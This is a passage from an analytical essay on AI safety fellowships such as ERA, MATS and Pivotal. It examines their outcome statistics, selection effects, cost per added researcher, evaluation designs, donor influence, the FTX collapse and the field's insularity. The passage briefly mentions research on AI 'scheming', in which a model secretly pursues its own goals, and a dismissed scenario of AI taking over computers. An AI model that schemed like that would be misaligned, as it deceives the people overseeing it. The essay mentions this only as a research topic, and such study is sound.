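In a comment under his post, Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni, or around 30 people, worked at the companies building the most advanced AI but not on their safety teams. Some may do useful work, but a funder who thinks these companies are creating the danger might count them against a programme's benefits, and can't do that using the 80% figure.

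The programmes' own figures are newer but rarely more complete. ERA's current *Alumni outcomes* page reports more than 200 fellows and lists 27 with their employers, including the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and Apollo Research, but gives no overall rate. The list is a little out of date, since it places Claire Dennis at GovAI while her profile on the same page has her at Microsoft. Häberli and colleagues name employers of Pivotal's 129 alumni and three organizations that alumni founded, but also give no rate.

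In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows and said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had cofounded AI safety start-ups. In an earlier call, MATS had limited both percentages to people who finished before 2025, which is sensible because recent fellows may not have had time to find a job. Applicants who saw only the newer call wouldn't know about this limit.

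MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Its table of outcomes seems even less reliable, because it puts 94% of respondents from the latest cohort at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs. Either the categories overlap heavily or the table contains a mistake.

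In the same survey, the benefit of MATS that alumni mentioned most often was improved skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Better skills can improve a researcher's work wherever they go, but a stronger CV may only help a fellow beat another applicant to the same job, which adds much less to the field.

### Would they have got there anyway?

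Fellowships choose people who are already likely to succeed. Iyngkarran Kumar, one of the six former fellows ERA profiled in 2023, said it was "highly likely" that he wouldn't have had his current position without the fellowship. He may well be right about that position. But before ERA he had already taken a course on AI safety, organized a reading group at Durham and written his dissertation on interpreting neural networks. Without the fellowship, he would quite possibly have found a different job in the same field.

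Selection can make a programme appear to have a large benefit even if it has no effect. Graduates of elite American colleges earn more than other graduates, but they were also stronger candidates when they applied. *Elite Schools and Opting-In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) compared people who had applied to and been accepted by similar colleges, and found that men who attended more selective ones no longer earned more. ERA accepted only about one in 20 applications in 2023, so simply comparing its fellows with other graduates would be at least as misleading.

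Asking fellows what they would have done without a programme is easy but unreliable. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" is a very weak claim. BERI's survey of its collaborators also relied on guesses about what would have happened otherwise, from people who had reason to be grateful.

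As in BERI's survey, more than half of the alumni asked for the MATS analysis didn't reply. Of the 72 who did (46%), 78% were working on AI alignment. Depending on what the non-respondents were doing, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the programme was excellent or mediocre.

Satisfaction scores are an even less direct measure of whether a programme was worth its cost. Pivotal's fellows rate the programme 8.8 out of 10, and Häberli and colleagues warn that such scores "could be easily gamed". A programme could raise its score by providing better lunches and gentler feedback. ERA worried about this too. Scores can also mislead when nobody is gaming them. NextBillion, a publication on business and development, describes an advisory service for farmers that received more favourable than unfavourable ratings, although a randomized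 trial found that it had failed to increase their knowledge of good farming practices, its main purpose.

For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, audited 17 of them, including ERA and MATS but not Pivotal or SERI. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Thomas-Walters drew particular attention to MATS's finding that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might have entered the field without the programme.

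She also points out that a fellowship adds to the field only if the job a fellow gets would otherwise have gone to someone worse, or to nobody. If a think tank hires a former fellow over a second choice who is nearly as good, it gains little, even if the fellow would never have applied without the programme. She cites a review of the job market by Weronika Żurek, which estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. The review suggests that the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers rather than juniors. If so, each additional junior researcher adds less to the field than in 2023.

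Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that his programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, so it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Speeding people up is a real benefit, but showing it requires different evidence, because a programme that saves everyone six months might not change who is working in the field three years later.

### What one more researcher costs

Open Philanthropy recommended £661,720 for ERA's 2023 fellowship, or about £21,300 for each of the 31 fellows ($26,500 at the exchange rate when the grant was made). MATS offers each fellow $27,000 in stipend and computing allowance and also pays for housing, meals and staff, but its programme is four weeks longer.

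If all 31 fellows would have entered the field anyway, the grant added no researchers to it, though it may have had other benefits. The table gives the cost if some of them entered because of ERA.

| Share who entered only because of ERA | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | £213,000 |
| 20% | 6.2 | £107,000 |
| 40% | 12.4 | £53,000 |

Nobody knows which row is closest. The cost per fellow is also uncertain, because Open Philanthropy doesn't break the grant down. Some of the money may have paid for staff outside the summer, support for former fellows or preparations for the next round. If a quarter went on these, the fellowship itself cost about £16,000 per person. However, Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance* reproduces a record of £611,738 for the 2024 summer fellowship, which suggests that a single summer uses most of a grant this size. Open Philanthropy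 updated the amount in April 2025, so the published figure may differ from what ERA expected to spend in 2023. The grant amount also excludes the time spent by unpaid mentors and rejected applicants.

Whether £107,000 is a good price depends on what the new researcher does. It would be a bargain for someone who works productively for ten years, but not for someone who leaves after one, particularly since an employer or another funder also has to pay that year's salary.

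An external assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small teams to work on a project, allows a rough comparison. The camp commissioned it from Arb Research, whose directors were former participants. Holton and Yagudin of Arb looked up 101 participants and found that 21 had first published on AI or its safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, they judged that 8 of the 101 had plausibly changed direction. They estimated that the camp turned 5% to 10% of participants into new researchers.

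The camp's proposed budgets ran from $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 people, which works out to $6,000 to $60,000 for each new researcher. ERA would have had to bring 44% of its fellows into the field to match even the $60,000 figure. The comparison is unfair to ERA if its full-time fellowship produces better researchers, and Holton and Yagudin didn't try to measure quality. They also had no comparison group, so some of the eight people they counted might have changed direction without the camp.

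The benefit of starting careers sooner can be valued in a similar way. Holton and Yagudin estimate that funding an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. At that rate, ERA's grant could have paid for a little over ten years of work from existing researchers. If ERA's only benefit were to start careers sooner, each of its 31 fellows would need to start about four months earlier to match that. A smaller gain would be enough if the fellows' work during the summer was valuable, since eight weeks from 31 people is nearly five years of work.

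### Studies with a comparison group

The closest randomized trials tested career advice rather than a research fellowship. Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work that benefits animals, ran two, one testing a single career call of about an hour and the other an online course of about nine weeks. It registered its plans in advance. It randomly invited 68 of the 134 applicants for a call and 161 of the 321 applicants for the course, and emailed the rest to apologize that it couldn't provide the service.

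Six months later, the share of people who had found a new role that they thought would help animals was about 10 percentage points higher in the group invited to a call than in the comparison group. Among those invited to take the course, the share who had made small changes to their long-term career plans was about 20 points higher. These would be impressive effects for such cheap services.

People in the control groups were less likely to answer the final survey. If those who replied differed from those who didn't, the treatment and control groups were no longer comparable, and much of the benefit of random assignment was lost. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked people's jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied. Those results looked promising too, and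 didn't depend on survey responses.

Fodor and Tidmarsh compared people who attended an effective altruism conference in Australia in 2023 with people who didn't, surveying both before the event and six months after it. They found no change in behaviour, but the study was too small to settle much. A reader of the survey used a calculator built by Willem Sleegers and found that, with 40 people in one group and 38 in the other, the study had only a 22.8% chance of detecting a difference of about the size observed. It would have needed around 200 people in each group for an 80% chance.

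*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024), a far larger study, uses admissions cutoffs to compare applicants in Texas who narrowly made or missed the required test score at any of 35 universities. Compared with those who just missed, the typical applicant who just got in was 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8% more. One extra point on a test would hardly change someone's earnings by that much, so most of the difference must have come from getting in.

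### Following the people who just missed out

A fellowship already has the applicant records it needs for a similar comparison. ERA interviewed 80 people in 2023 and accepted 31, so it had scores and contact details for 49 serious candidates it did not accept. After 18 months, it could look up all 80 and count how many in each group work full time on existential risk.

Thomas-Walters recommends deciding in advance what counts as success and having someone classify the jobs without knowing which applicants were accepted. The programme would also have to protect applicants' data, since they supplied their scores for a different purpose. It could ask new applicants for permission on the application form. One reader suggested paying rejected applicants $50 to answer a survey. This would have cost $2,450 for ERA's 49 rejected applicants, or about 0.3% of the 2023 grant.

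The comparison would be cheap, but one cohort is too small. Even if the fellowship did nothing, chance would make the groups differ somewhat. Suppose that about half the people in each group would enter the field without it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The smallest difference that meets both standards is approximately:

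2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/31 + 1/49)) = 0.32

The study could therefore reliably detect only a difference of roughly 30 percentage points or more, for example if 80% of fellows entered the field compared with 50% of those ERA turned down. If the true effect were 20 points, as in the middle row of the cost table, the study would miss it more than half the time, and ERA might wrongly conclude that the fellowship didn't work.

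Combining several cohorts of the same size would help:

| Cohorts combined | Accepted | Turned down | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 49 | 32 points |
| 3 | 93 | 147 | 19 points |
| 5 | 155 | 245 | 14 points |
| 10 | 310 | 490 | 10 points |

ERA would have needed a decade to collect ten cohorts at its old rate of one a year. Several programmes could collect ten between them in two or three years, provided they all used the same definition of success. The result would be an average across the programmes, so a poor one could go unnoticed.

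A larger sample wouldn't fix the other problem, which is that the 31 had better scores than the 49. ERA could instead compare just the last ten people it accepted with the first ten it rejected, who were probably almost equally good. But with ten in each group, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 63 points. Another option is regression discontinuity, which uses everyone's scores to estimate how outcomes rise with the score and whether they jump at the cutoff. This makes better use of the data, but it needs many applicants near the cutoff, and no single fellowship has enough.

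A lottery among near-equal applicants would give a cleaner comparison. ERA could accept its top 21 candidates as usual, then draw lots for the last ten places among the next 20, so that only chance would separate those who got in from those who didn't. After ten rounds, with 100 people in each group, the programmes could reliably detect a difference of about 20 points. Applicants should know about the lottery before they apply. One reader suggested giving those who lose the draw a certificate saying they reached the final group. This would ease their disappointment, but it might also help their careers and so slightly reduce the measured effect.

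Kidd doubts that lotteries are worth it for MATS. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he thinks they would resent working with someone picked at random. He also says that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long wait when advanced AI may be only a few years away. Both objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to looking up people whom MATS rejected two years ago, as Thomas-Walters pointed out to him.

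Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, raised a harder objection. They believed that the best three participants often achieve more than the other twelve put together, so a study of the last people admitted would miss most of the benefit. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. For a funder, a study of applicants around the cutoff is much more useful for deciding whether to pay for ten more places than for deciding whether to close the programme.

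Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship, and ERA referred some of its own to other programmes in 2023. If half the rejected group went to MATS or Pivotal and did well, ERA's measured effect would be small even if fellowships helped a great deal. If programmes shared their lists, with permission, they could distinguish rejected applicants who attended another fellowship from those who attended none, although chance would no longer make those two groups comparable.

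Better evidence may already exist. According to Kidd, Open Philanthropy has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has not published the investigations. In 2023 ERA was also conducting an evaluation that it said it might publish. The audit prompted ML4Good to release an assessment it had used in a funding application and to promise a comparison group for its next cohort.

None of these designs would show whether a fellow's job would otherwise have gone to someone just as good, so a programme has to ask employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking at the time of hiring, when managers still remember the rest of the shortlist and what they would have done if the fellow hadn't applied.

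## Protecting students and academic independence

A programme can place most of its fellows in the field and still treat them badly, for instance by pressing them to leave a degree early or never letting them hear from anyone who thinks the field is mistaken. Critics also worry that a few donors pay for so many of the courses and stipends.

### What donors may choose

By mid-2023, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars to bring people into work on the risk of AI escaping human control, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post story reprinted by Anchorage Daily News. Some of the money funded a fellowship that paid student organizers up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. The top rate was about $1,500 a week, almost twice what SERI now pays student researchers. Students with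 this fellowship led many of the AI safety groups that had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half.

Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics work, said the conversation about AI had been "hijacked". She and others in her field argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Donors can divert attention in this way without changing anyone's mind. If a club on one subject has free books and a paid organizer, and a club on another has neither, curious students will mostly join the first.

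Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that racist algorithms also deserve a strong response, but that too few people were working on the more speculative risks. He pointed out that pandemics had also seemed theoretical before the coronavirus. In the EA Forum discussion *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee added that it was encouraging to see students take these neglected dangers seriously.

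Levine's argument was a good one for AI in 2016, when Open Philanthropy began to prioritize it, but is weaker now that AI is popular. ERA's AI categories received nearly six times as many applications as nuclear war in 2023, so a donor who wants to support neglected subjects might now pay for more fellows who study nuclear war.

Universities already have rules that limit what donors can decide. CASE's *Donor Control and Donor Influence* (2024), a standard for university fundraisers, lets a donor name the purpose of a gift but not keep control over its use, for example by insisting on choosing or vetoing scholarship winners. For professors' posts, the University of Michigan wants the gift agreement to state that the university will fill them through its own procedures and in line with academic freedom. A donor could therefore pay for ten fellowships on nuclear war, but the programme would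 have to choose the fellows.

Yale enforced this distinction in the 1990s. Lee Bass, an oil magnate, had given $20 million for courses on Western civilization and then wanted a say in who taught them. Yale returned the money, according to BestColleges' *Donor Influence on the Academic Experience* (2021).

George Mason University in Virginia gave the conservative Charles Koch Foundation a say in hiring and firing professors in return for millions of dollars, according to CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university*. Administrators had denied for years that the foundation's money harmed academic freedom. When the agreements came out, the university's president admitted that they fell short of his standards. The foundation responded that they were old and inactive, and that its role was to support the ideas of professors and students. The foundation's later *2018 George Mason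 University Economics Agreement* (2021) offers $5 million and leaves the choice of people to the department's own procedures. The university also tightened its rules after a committee it had asked to review hundreds of agreements flagged nearly 30 of them, AP's *George Mason tightens donor rules after uproar over Koch* reports.

Some academics favor stricter limits. A $50 million gift to Saint Louis University had given the donor a right to choose faculty. A 2018 motion in the university's *Faculty Senate Ad Hoc Committee on Donor Influence Policy* stated that donors shouldn't help determine the curriculum or direct money to particular students, professors or research projects. SERI might not meet that standard, because Open Philanthropy intended its $1.5 million grant to support the work of two professors, Luby and Edwards. Under CASE's standard, the grant looks like an ordinary gift for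 a specific purpose, as long as Stanford chooses the staff and students.

None of these rules does much about a donor who pays students directly. Open Philanthropy's fellowship for organizers did this, so the university had no gift to refuse. The rules also can't stop a programme from guessing what its funder wants. Ryan Kidd has said that MATS studied how its main funder made decisions so that it could choose mentors the funder would support. This is sensible management, but it lets a donor influence what fellows study without giving any instructions.

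The evidence from Stanford is more reassuring. Climate change was the most common topic among SERI's first applicants, even though a donor concerned about AI was funding it. Edwards, whose post depended on grants and gifts, told the Washington Post in 2023 that AI would not take over the computers it needed to end humanity. He expected people to stay "in the loop" for another 20 or 30 years. He evidently felt free to contradict his largest donor publicly.

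A programme can protect academic independence by stating in its grant agreement that the donor has no vote on fellows, mentors or conclusions. It should also let fellows propose subjects the donor didn't suggest, and try to find at least one funder with different priorities.

### What the FTX collapse did to students

Relying on one donor can also leave a student with no income. The FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking body of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and aimed to spend up to $1 billion that year. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June, and counts more than $13 million for research projects linked to universities. On November 11, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably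 not honour its promises.

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate at Cambridge that October. The fund had awarded him $158,000 for tuition and living costs but had not yet paid him. His college gave him until January 31 to find other money. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day.

The best-known student programmes escaped this because most of their money came from Open Philanthropy. It recommended $2,047,268 for the third round of MATS, in a grant it dates to November 2022, the month FTX failed. It also funded ERA's fellowship the following summer. SERI's listed funders up to June 2022 did not include FTX. Stanford as a whole did receive gifts from FTX, which a lawsuit put at about $5.5 million, and it promised to return them all (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*). Stanford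 said the money was largely for preventing and studying pandemics.

Programmes that were still looking for money struggled more. Open Philanthropy paused most of its longtermist grants after the collapse, though it promised in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* to honour existing commitments and avoid damaging disruption to its core grantees. It kept considering urgent requests and later recommended $753,162 to help individuals who had lost Future Fund grants move on to other work. That would have covered fewer than five people at the amount Kettnaker expected for a doctorate, but supporting someone for a few months between jobs costs much less.

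Grantees who had received FTX's money had to worry about losing it. American bankruptcy law can force people to repay money they received in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, and in February 2023 FTX asked recipients to return payments by the end of the month. One student told Howcroft that hundreds of others probably had grants of $10,000 to $50,000. According to the *FTX Examiner Report*, FTX's lawyers eventually reviewed more than 1,200 charitable donations and decided that pursuing the smallest would cost more than it would recover. But the court didn't appoint the examiner until more than a year after the collapse, so students could have spent that long not knowing whether they could keep their grants.

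Larger organizations could more easily afford to pay. *Habryka's quick takes* reports that Effective Ventures' American charity, the parent of several effective altruist projects, asked the court to let it settle for $22.5 million, all it had received in 2022. A reply said that its projects wouldn't have to contribute. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, returned its grant minus legal and administrative costs. The center's *Funding from FTX* explains that the decision was easy because the center had spent little of the money and had other supporters. A fellowship that had already paid its stipends would have found it much harder to return a grant.

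The collapse therefore hurt individual grantees more than it hurt SERI, MATS or ERA. But those three were safe largely because they depended on a different donor, and SERI would have been in serious trouble if Open Philanthropy had failed instead. A programme can reduce the danger to fellows by holding the money for all their stipends before it sends offers. For 30 fellows at ERA's present rate, that is £300,000. A doctoral student needs a longer guarantee, preferably a written promise from the university to cover at least the rest of the academic year.

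### One community's assumptions

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online magazine Transformer, argues that AI safety researchers have formed an insular community with its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. They cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of them live with, date and employ each other. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing a team, told the magazine that hiring someone he knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Such a community can share a mistaken idea for years because few of its members have any reason to challenge it.

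This may lead students to waste work. Researchers who study how computers process language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI model, keep rediscovering old methods. Another group of researchers has compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, to research on ape language 50 years ago. They take the risk seriously but fear that researchers who are worried about it will read too much into what they see. A fellow whose mentor, manager and friends all share that worry may never meet anyone who would point this out.

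Speed is a good reason for AI safety researchers to post papers before peer review. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and a leading conference has condemned reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviews. Most machine learning researchers now post their papers before review, so the practice is not unique to AI safety.

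Edwards noticed that online forums partly serve as peer review, because writers revise their posts after reading comments. He liked the clear writing but called the forums an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Comments help most when some commenters have different training from the writer, and much less when everyone learned the subject from the same course.

Some organizers have deliberately made this separation worse. When Gabriel Mukobi announced the Stanford AI Alignment group in 2022, he planned to focus on students and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because he feared for the young field's reputation. His email to students about the group's seminar mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism. Many professors did dismiss the subject then, and Mukobi told the Washington Post he understood why some people found the movement cultish.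 But sceptical professors were the people best placed to tell his students where the arguments were weak.

ERA tried harder than most programmes to avoid this. In 2023 it invited speakers from the effective altruism community, as well as people who were ambivalent about it and people who criticized it. It told fellows in writing that it had no official line on most questions, that its staff disagreed with each other, and that fellows should speak up if they felt pressure to think a certain way. ERA says the speakers in the opening workshop openly contradicted each other on basic issues. It had only medium confidence that this had encouraged fellows to explore different views, and it wasn't sure anyone could reproduce the culture with different people.

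ERA gave its fellows some outside perspectives but could have done more. Of the 33 events it lists individually, 18 featured people from just three organizations: CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute and Rethink Priorities, which was then ERA's host. David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University, who was further removed from the field, questioned it in a talk on "existential risk pessimism", and Audra Mitchell of the Balsillie School of International Affairs ran a workshop on why people try to imagine the future at all. Both sessions took place in the seventh of eight weeks, when fellows had little time left to change their projects. ERA could have moved them to the second week.

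These talks probably helped, but fellows may enjoy a debate and still keep the assumptions they arrived with. A better protection is to have a qualified outsider read each fellow's plan in the first fortnight. The outsider should work in the relevant discipline, have no grant from the programme's main donor, and say whether somebody has already done the project or shown that it won't work. Reviewing 31 fellows' plans at two hours each would take 62 hours, less than two weeks of one person's time. Managers can also help fellows submit to an ordinary conference afterwards. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, found that some safety researchers avoided academic venues partly because they didn't know how to write the papers, and a fellowship can teach that.

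Criticism from inside the community has the same problem with donors. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The funder deserves credit for paying for an article that criticizes its field, but a programme that wants independent critics will have to look beyond the people its donor already supports.

### Leaving a degree and finding a job

A student who believes that AI could end humanity within a few years may see little point in finishing a degree. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described a similar impatience among researchers, some of whom feel they can't stand around writing papers. Programmes can unintentionally add to the pressure. ERA tells applicants that the next two or three years could be critical. An organizer who earns $80,000 from a club also has a strong reason to make its work look urgent.

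Programmes don't publish how many students have left degrees for this reason, so the number is hard to estimate. Mukobi, the most prominent student in the Washington Post story, went on to a master's degree. SERI reduces the risk by requiring fellows in its ten-week programme to still be Stanford students the following year. ERA and Pivotal can't use the same rule because they admit people from anywhere and at many career stages, but they could refuse to let an undergraduate start during term without written permission to return.

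MATS received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, according to Transformer, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. If 2,000 or more people finish fellowships this year, as Weronika Żurek estimates, many will probably take a second or third because they can't find a permanent job. Stipends help with rent, but a 27-year-old who has done three fellowships may have no pension or sick pay, and may find it awkward to explain the gap to an employer in another field.

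The organizers' best reply is that a short fellowship lets a student find out in one summer whether the work suits them, while a doctorate takes several years. This is a good argument for a first fellowship but a poor one for a third. Programmes could publish how many former fellows are in permanent jobs, temporary posts, further fellowships and none of these. They could also tell applicants who have already done two fellowships what a third is likely to add.

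Some fellows take jobs at the AI companies whose products worry them, as Open Philanthropy intended. According to the Washington Post, it set out in 2016 to build a supply of young people who would join leading AI companies and press for change from inside. Holden Karnofsky, who explained the strategy, was married to a cofounder of Anthropic by the time the story ran. Students who hear that joining a company is the responsible choice should know about such ties, though the ties don't show that any grant was improper.

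People inside the companies disagree about whether the plan works. A researcher who joins one may get access to the newest models and a chance to fix a problem before release. However, a former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that the company's lawyers and communications staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people would take on. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). More senior people had already made much the same argument. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that safety had come second to products.

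A view count doesn't show whether Coxon was right, and people who stay and quietly improve a model rarely make the news. The answer also depends on the job, since testing a model for dangerous abilities is very different from making it more capable. A programme that brings in recruiters from Anthropic or OpenAI could also invite someone who left. Mentors whose employer is hiring should tell fellows so at the first meeting, and no fellow should need a mentor's approval to apply elsewhere.

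### Complaints, disclosure and a responsible professor

Fellows are in a weak position to complain about a mentor or manager whose reference they need, especially if that person is friends with their next employer. In a small field, a fellow who annoys one person could reasonably fear losing several opportunities.

People can report harassment or discrimination by BERI's staff, contractors or board members to the executive director, or anonymously to John Ford, a professional mediator who doesn't work for BERI. The second route matters most when the complaint is about the director. But BERI's published notice concerns harassment and discrimination, so it isn't clear that a fellow could use it to complain about a mentor who took credit for her results. It is also hard to stay anonymous in a laboratory with three people. And a mediator can usually only help people reach an agreement, so the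 programme still needs somebody with the power to remove a mentor. It could give that power to one board member who has no part in choosing fellows, and give everyone that person's address on the first day.

Fellows at an independent programme need an outside contact more than university students do, because students can usually also go to their university's complaints office. Fellows may have nobody to turn to except the programme, even if they work near a university.

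BERI is only partly transparent about its donors. It names only those who have given explicit permission and combines the rest into a single total for each year. In one respect its list is more useful than a tax filing, because it may name the person who advised a gift instead of the foundation that sent the money. This matters because BERI has received so much through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. BERI respects its donors' wish for privacy, and someone who gives $50 to a charity that buys laptops hardly needs to be named. A programme that shapes what students study has less reason to keep its donors anonymous. It could name every donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of its budget, and decline large gifts from anyone who won't agree to be named.

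At George Mason, everyone knew about the Koch money but not what the agreements allowed, so disclosing donors' names alone would not have revealed the problem. *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*, an article from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), criticizes administrators for asking people to trust them while taking part of their pay from donor-funded foundations. It estimates that the president received 75% of his salary that way. Student programmes should therefore publish the terms of their large grants as well as their donors' names, with private details removed.

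A short conflict-of-interest rule can require anyone who chooses fellows to declare close friends, relatives, partners and former students among the applicants, and to let someone else mark those applications. It can also require mentors to declare their employer and any large shareholding in an AI company, and staff who hope to work for a donor to leave the discussion of that donor's grant. Because so many people in the community know each other, the programme will have to use this rule often and may need to borrow a marker from another programme.

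Inside a university, one professor should be responsible for all this, because a department can question a professor about a reading list or a complaint in ways it can't question a club. Edwards told the Washington Post that Stanford's new class on AI alignment would be "a regular Stanford class", without students or outside experts as teachers. The responsible professor also needs a secure salary to be free to refuse donors. Luby could presumably turn down a donor and keep his job, while Edwards would have had more to lose. ERA and Pivotal have no such professor, so they would need an independent board member who can refuse a gift, order a change to the programme and speak to fellows without the staff present.
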